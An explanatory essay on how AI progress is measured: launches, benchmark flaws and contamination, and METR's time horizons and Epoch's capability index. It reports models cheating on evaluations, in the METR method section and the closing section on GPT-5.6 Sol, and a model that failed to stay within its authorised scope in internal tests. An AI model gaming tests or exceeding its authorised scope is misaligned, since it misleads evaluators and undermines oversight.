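When GPT-5 launched, METR, a research organisation that tests how difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, published an estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for the model's time horizon. This means that GPT-5 should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Wildeford had forecast 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90 per cent chance that the figure would fall between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. He concluded that progress was on trend and left his median date for AGI at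 2033, though others, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, revised their forecasts.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 and earlier models on the same set of tasks. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, o3 had one of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, roughly 25 times GPT-4's. METR's range for GPT-5 is 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the estimate for o3, so the measurement can't firmly establish that GPT-5 was better than o3, the model it replaced. It does contradict the view that the launch showed little had happened since GPT-4. In the same month that The New Yorker suggested a stall, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) noted that recent progress on autonomous tasks might have been even faster than the long-term trend.

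The backlash was much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI progress had stalled. A broken router, missing models and a Death Star image would probably have produced bad reviews anyway, so she might put the chance of bad reviews at 90 per cent if progress had stalled and 60 per cent if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her estimate only to 27 per cent. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece that Bloomberg Government carried, describes professionals who found their working systems broken overnight, which is a good reason to distrust a supplier but a weak reason to change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

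Wildeford drew one conclusion against fast progress from GPT-5. The o3 results that OpenAI showed in December 2024 were so far above expectations that some people thought reasoning models might improve explosively during 2025. If they had been right, GPT-5 should have been far above the trend, and it wasn't. This inference is sound because explosive improvement and progress on trend would have produced different measurements.

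Later results were evidence against a stall. By the end of 2025, METR had measured time horizons of 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 138 minutes for GPT-5 on the same tasks. In May 2026, METR began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Marcus was right that GPT-5 was an incremental advance and that OpenAI had no clear technical lead, but one disappointing launch was not nearly enough evidence for his larger conclusion.

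Incremental advances can also feel like leaps. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the late-2025 models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seemed to him an "inflection point", because a modest improvement had suddenly made many harder programming problems solvable. Users notice when a model becomes good enough for their own work, and the timing depends on that work as much as on the rate of progress.

### Launches that made progress look faster

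OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*. ChatGPT was new to most of the public, and Storm calls it "a total novelty", but programmers could already pay to use models from the same family, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's website. ChatGPT added training for conversation and a free page where anyone could type a question.

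A forecaster who knew the earlier models therefore had little reason to change her view of what AI could do, but she had very good reason to revise her estimate of how many people wanted it. Someone who first encountered AI that week could easily have mistaken several years of progress for a sudden leap, and anyone who expects another such leap will find most later launches disappointing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek benefited from a similar effect when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Mowshowitz judges that R1 was good but well behind the best American models. He thinks people overrated it because of a misleading story that it had cost only six million dollars, and because DeepSeek's popular app let users watch the model reason. He believes AGI is probably coming and had an obvious interest in disputing that GPT-5 was a failure, but his explanation is a reason to discount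 hype as well as disappointment.

### Thirty hours and 1 hour 53 minutes

A launch claim can also mislead by using a familiar unit for an unfamiliar quantity. In September 2025 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had worked autonomously for 30 hours while building an entire software application (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*). A customer quoted in the announcement also spoke of "30+ hours of autonomous coding" (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*). METR then measured the model's time horizon at 113 minutes, which commenters on *tdko's shortform* compared with those of rival models. One of them wrote that the result had lowered his trust in Anthropic's publicity.

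The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's 30 hours is how long the system kept working, while METR's figure describes how difficult a task the system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against confusing the two and adds that AI systems typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model with a horizon of about two hours might therefore spend well under an hour on a task that would take a person two hours.

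Running time can be long for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A slow model takes longer to do the same work, and a large job may consist of many small ones. METR, for example, would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, if a software application divides into pieces that would each take a programmer an hour, a model with a two-hour horizon might build it by working through them for 30 hours.

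The success rates differ as well. METR's figure comes from repeated attempts at many tasks, whereas Anthropic's 30 hours comes from a run that it chose to publicise, which makes it a demonstration. To compare the two, a forecaster would need to know how long a programmer would have taken to build the same application. The forum post *We are on an exponential curve* treated the 30 hours as a jump far above METR's trend, and one reader rightly advised waiting for METR's own evaluation. METR's later table gives 122 minutes, with a range from about one hour to just over four. That estimate is imprecise, but even the top of the range is far below 30 hours.

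### Models the public can't use

Launch dates also give a biased record of when capabilities appear, because companies finish models before they release them. METR's public chart has the same limitation, since METR publishes a result only after the model is public, and it tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. OpenAI showed o3's results about four months before it released the model. *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a delay of four months hides almost a full doubling. If the best internal models are L months ahead of public ones, and time horizons double every D months, then

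best internal horizon = best public horizon × 2^(L/D)

Using product launches to measure AI progress assumes that companies' internal models follow the same trend as their released ones. If the delay between development and release is constant, every capability appears late by the same amount and the measured rate of progress is still correct, but a changing delay distorts it. For example, if the delay grows from two months to six over a two-year period, the public sees only 20 months of progress in 24 months. A true doubling time of 4 months then looks like 4.8, and forecasters see a slowdown that didn't happen. If companies started releasing models sooner, progress would appear to speed up even if the true rate hadn't changed.

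The delay changes for several reasons. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model instead of GPT-5 but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so the company aimed for a useful model that was cheap to run. Mowshowitz points out that a company with an outstanding coding model may hesitate to sell it because competitors would use it too. Companies also hold models back for safety, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Reuters reported that in September of that year OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next public release was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

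A model may be unreleased because it isn't finished. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more capable than its predecessor, but it wasn't reliable enough to sell, and o3 disappointed many people on release after its impressive results in December. Forecasters of capability should allow for the delay before launch, while forecasters of adoption can mostly use the launch date, because customers can't adopt a model before it is available.

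### What launches show well

Launches provide good evidence about cost, since anyone can buy the product and check. When Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, and his team ran a standard test, it cost $30 with GPT-5 and $400 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Futurism reported. Opus 4.1 was more accurate, so GPT-5's advantage was its price. A price can understate what a product costs to run if the company is selling at a loss, but it is still what customers would pay today, which matters a lot for adoption.

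Product launches show how much usability matters. After GPT-5's launch, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and among Plus subscribers it rose from 7 to 24 per cent. Reasoning models had been available for months, but subscribers had to pick them from a confusing menu. Curiosity about a new product may explain some of the increase, but much of it probably came from GPT-5's router, which chose the model for users.

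Third, a launch shows how much demand there is, if one counts users instead of complaints. According to Marcus, about 3,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly one user in 230,000. Traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models about doubled within a day of the launch. Early traffic includes many people who are only trying the product, so usage and revenue some months later are a better guide to lasting demand.

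## What a benchmark score shows

Customers judge a new model on whatever work they bring to it, while a benchmark tests every model on the same problems and usually produces a single percentage. Evaluators choose the problems, the software the model runs in, the number of attempts allowed, how to mark the answers and which numbers to publish. Any of these choices can change the percentage substantially, even when the model stays the same.

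### Choosing the problems

GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. Nobody can observe that directly, so the score counts how many answers to primary-school word problems exactly match the correct ones. Whether that count reveals much about reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

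For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Twelve per cent relied entirely on questions that were easy to obtain, and another 27 per cent relied on them in part. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

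Questions chosen for convenience can be a poor sample of the skill being tested. Many benchmarks borrow from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The percentages they report are based on reviewers' judgements, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but readers have to take that on trust.

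*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. The first is convergent validity, which means that models that do well on one mathematics test should also do well on others. The second is discriminant validity, which means that mathematics tests should agree with each other more closely than with tests of something else. A test can pass both checks and still differ from the job a forecaster cares about. Epoch AI's example is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems with quick feedback and little need to multitask. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI could automate that research.

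### Running the model

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same day. The harnesses differed mainly in how much the model could remember.

OpenAI had run into the problem in July, when Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised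 long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 per cent to 38.3, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI sells the settings it recommends and had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that memory affects the result. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it selected, while the Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the run cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, whereas reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter. Some of the extra reasoning under the standard harness probably went into recovering what Astra had already worked out.

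Both numbers are correct, and which one a forecaster should use depends on the question. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, so its score suits comparisons between models. The adapter is closer to how people use Astra in OpenAI's own products, so its score better indicates what Astra can do for a customer.

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the harness does, for the same reason it matters in a demonstration. WeirdML, a test of unusual programming problems, allows five submissions. Epoch AI calculated that 87 per cent of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had been solved by at least one model, when the best score for any single system was 80.9 per cent.

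### Marking the answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, then changes the code. Hidden automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

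The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gave the function any other name would fail. Other tests checked for additional repairs that the model had no way to infer.

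The 59.4 per cent applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If the rest are sound, a model that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty questions were keeping scores near 80 per cent, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's audit makes that doubt harder to maintain.

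Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers got into the model's training data. For one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly linked it to a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit them, although a further check looked for cases where it had revealed too much. The exercise shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

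OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then had to withdraw the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement put the figure at 27.4 per cent, and engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks put it at 34.1 per cent. Meanwhile, models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

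If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing correctly or remembering the answer. Faulty marking can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the total doesn't show which effect was larger.

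Benchmarks outside programming have such faults too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 to 43 problems.

### Publishing the number

The most widely repeated comparison after Astra's launch was between its 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a remarkable jump in two months.

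A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 per cent of the games. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, so 100 per cent is probably well above an ordinary human result. ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the adapter and at its maximum effort setting, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

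Small differences between scores deserve little attention unless the publisher gives a margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of their benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If 500 problems are a random sample of some larger class, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead on a launch page may be due to chance. In the corrected top tier of FrontierMath, where OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra, a single problem is worth 2.3 points.

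### Saturation and the logit scale

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. A very hard benchmark has the same problem with weak models, because a bad model and a somewhat better one both score zero. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off near the top.

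A straight line through the percentages is a poor way to extrapolate such a curve. The usual remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit, draw the straight line there and convert back:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p). Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 10 per cent in its first year and 40 per cent in its second. The odds rose sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3. If the trend is a straight line on the logit scale, the odds rise sixfold every year, so they reach 4 in the third year, which corresponds to a score of 80 per cent.

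| Year | Logit | Score, extrapolated on the logit scale | Score, extrapolated as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | −2.20 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 (observed) | −0.41 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.39 | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 4.97 | 99.3% | 130% |

The line fitted to percentages underestimates progress in the third year and predicts an impossible score in the fifth. The line fitted to logits is a better default, but it can also be wrong because progress can speed up or slow down on any scale. It also assumes that a perfect model would score 100 per cent, which is false if the benchmark contains faulty problems.

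Before its audit, OpenAI had noticed that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. If the maximum possible score was 100 per cent, the odds (the score divided by its distance from the maximum) increased by a factor of 1.4. If faulty tests lowered the maximum to 83.6 per cent, the odds increased by a factor of 3.5, and the apparent slowdown may have been largely an effect of those tests. But the factor would be 2.7 with a maximum of 85 per cent, and 7 with a maximum of 82. Nobody knows the maximum that precisely, and contamination had raised the scores by an unknown amount, so the benchmark could no longer show how fast models were improving once scores were this close to the maximum.

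### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To extend a trend after a benchmark saturates, a forecaster has to connect that benchmark to the next one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, presents a method for doing this, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. When models have been tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark, their scores show how much harder the second one is. The index currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

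The method assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, which nobody observes directly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Rearranging the formula gives logit(expected score) = α(C − D), so if capability grows steadily, the expected score follows a straight line over time on the logit scale.

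The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen 0 and 1 without changing any predicted scores. A point therefore has no direct practical meaning. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more points on ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and about 35 on WeirdML. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4, at about 126, got 92 per cent on GSM8K but only 1 per cent on a mock version of the AIME. GPT-5, at 150, got 87 per cent on the mock AIME and 25 per cent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

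Epoch AI estimates that the best model's index rose from 126 in March 2023 to 143 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 162 in June 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. At 14 points a year, models would take about 11 months to cross the middle of ARC-AGI's range and two and a half years to cross the middle of WeirdML's. The early values are rough, with a 90 per cent interval of 121 to 130 for GPT-4.

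Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it covered only about a year before reasoning models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

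That objection is partly right. A different assumption about the shape of the curve could create an acceleration, and so could a shift in what companies train for, but a change of units couldn't, because it would stretch every interval equally. When Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on synthetic data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Faster progress on checkable problems since 2024 is well supported, but faster progress in general is much less certain.

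Combining benchmarks removes some of the faults of individual tests. Ho and colleagues checked how well their combined capability scores predicted METR's time horizons, which measure task length. The combined score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, against a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified on its own gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all. But averaging can't remove a bias that most of the tests share, such as a focus on short, tidy problems. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on coding than their combined scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves recognising places in images.

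If a single number for general ability predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, a benchmark named after a particular skill may largely measure general ability, which would weaken its construct validity. It is then easy to show that AI benchmarks of the same skill correlate (convergent validity), but harder to show that they correlate less with benchmarks of other skills (discriminant validity).

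### Tracking a trend with a flawed test

Benchmarks have practical advantages that other evidence lacks. They can be cheap to run, like the $30 test of GPT-5 mentioned earlier. Anyone with the problems and the harness can repeat the measurement, and a company can't choose tasks to suit its model when it runs the test. A forecaster can also compare this year's model with one from three years ago, which is almost impossible with demonstrations.

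Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of the criticism and still argue that a flawed test can track a trend as long as its flaws stay constant. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight. They are roughly right for scores in the middle of the range. Suppose 16 per cent of the problems reject every correct answer, and the score a model would get without that fault rises from 20 per cent to 50. The measured score rises from 17 per cent to 42, which on the logit scale is 92 per cent of the real improvement.

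ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that benchmark gains can reflect real progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recorded a score of 0.43 per cent under the standard harness for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The harness was awkward for all three models, so it alone can't explain the rise. Part of the gain may come from better note-taking, since ARC Prize noticed that Astra kept unusually dense and precise notes. Note-taking is a real skill, but it matters less in a product that preserves the model's reasoning.

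Contamination is harder to excuse because it doesn't stay constant. Each new generation of models can learn from answers that people have posted since the last one, so scores may rise faster than ability. Training aimed at a particular kind of test can have the same effect even if no answers have leaked. The defence is strongest when the problems are unseen, the harness is unchanged and the scores are well away from both the minimum and the maximum. SWE-bench Verified gradually stopped meeting these conditions. OpenAI still believes that it gave a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024, but by early 2026 scores on its 500 problems increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had already seen.

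## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person, instead of by a percentage score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this helps in tracking long-term trends. No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, an early model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on a common scale by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person.

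METR published the first results in March 2025, using a task collection now called Time Horizon 1 (TH1). It revised the collection in January 2026 (TH1.1) and moved to much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 (TH2). A model can have quite different time horizons on different versions, so a trend is only meaningful if all its points come from the same version.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

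METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would.

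METR then gives the model a harness, which it adjusts using a small set of practice tasks. Next, it runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can generate. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. A model can cheat by getting the program to record a success without doing the task as intended, so METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and correct the scores. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

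METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

logit(p) = α − β log₂(t)

Forecasters also apply the logit to benchmark scores. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β describes how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because log₂(t) rises by 1 whenever t doubles, each doubling of task length lowers the logit by β. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty score in arbitrary units.

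The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, where the logit is zero. At 80 per cent the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the logit is ln 4, or about 1.386. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the distance between the two horizons:

log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon) = 1.386 / β

When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdko. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, which is 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

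| Time the task takes a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its time horizon of about two hours doesn't separate the tasks it can do from the ones it can't. It has a fair chance at some tasks that take a person a whole working day, and it fails at some that take five minutes.

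### What 50 per cent success means

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar because reliability has been the main problem with current AI, and asks for results at 95% or 99%. Extrapolating from GPT-5's curve suggests a 95% horizon of just under 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard makes the horizon much shorter but has had little effect on the estimated speed of progress.

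The 50 per cent figure is also an average across tasks, many of which a system either always completes or always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AI systems and tasks in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. They would have expected about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

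This limits what a user can gain by trying again. GPT-5 failed all its attempts at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so six attempts would solve only about two thirds of them. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, six attempts would solve about 98 per cent. However, a user who learns which tasks to avoid has a much more reliable tool than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

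### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve.

| Model | 50% time horizon on TH1 | 50% time horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
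| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not measured | about 16 hours |

The first five TH1.1 values date from January 2026. They differ slightly from the values on METR's later chart because METR corrected a statistical mistake that March. The last model on that chart was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

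For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It removed or revised tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on or the marking program had errors. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1 and 91 times on TH1.1, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it acknowledges that it chose them without a rigid rule.

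METR also switched harnesses at the same time. On identical TH1 tasks, the new harness lowered o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Of the five models METR compared in detail, only o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old harness, so most of the movement in the series came from the tasks and from chance.

The doubling time depends at least as much on which years a forecaster includes. It was about 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but for models since 2024 it was 109 days on TH1 and 89 on TH1.1. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about a tenfold increase a year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results.

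In late 2025, 80% horizons grew less than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on TH1 was only 27 minutes. That was two minutes longer than GPT-5's, although its 50% horizon was twice as long. In the formula, β therefore fell from 0.57 to 0.41. Either the new model's success rate really fell more slowly as tasks got longer, or random variation had distorted the fitted curve.

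Chance probably explains much of the disagreement between the 50% and 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each AI system its own slope, β, with one that uses the same slope for all of them. The shared slope gave better predictions on 11 of 12 measures for tasks held out from the fit. With a shared slope, the two horizons always rise by the same factor, so the disagreement disappears. On that basis, the improvement from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 on that suite was probably between nothing and a doubling.

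### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, so the data only weakly limited how high its horizon could be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) highlights the resulting interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter that when METR staff call the measurement "extremely noisy", they "really mean it".

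Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and the interval is wide enough to support his conclusion.

TH1.1 has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours reflects this shortage of long tasks. Marcus argues that the problem affects only the 50% standard, because models still fail often enough for the tasks to be informative at the 80% standard. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours, which supports his argument. A forecaster who distrusts the 50% figures for the latest models can use the 80% series instead,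 at least until those values also approach 16 hours.

The missing tasks also lead people to underestimate models. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted in March 2026 that AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code written in C), jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. These were demonstrations, with the usual problem of selection, and the jobs, like the Bun port, had unusually exact specifications. Still, they show that a model with a horizon of half a day can complete some far longer projects.

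### How METR scores cheating

Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty about the longest time horizons. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings.

An invented example shows why the treatment of cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, completing eight honestly, cheating on six and failing six. It scores 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (8 out of 14) if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Going from 40 to 70 per cent multiplies the odds of success by 3.5. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this would make the time horizon more than four times as long, and on a flatter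 curve the increase would be even larger.

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend, because the model hasn't done the task. Counting it as failure fairly reflects how useful the model's output was, but can underestimate its ability, since it might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Discarding the runs probably overestimates ability if the model cheats most often on tasks it can't otherwise do. The lowest estimate, which comes from counting cheating as failure, is therefore the most relevant for forecasting reliability. The model's capability may be higher than this estimate, but the data can't show by how much.

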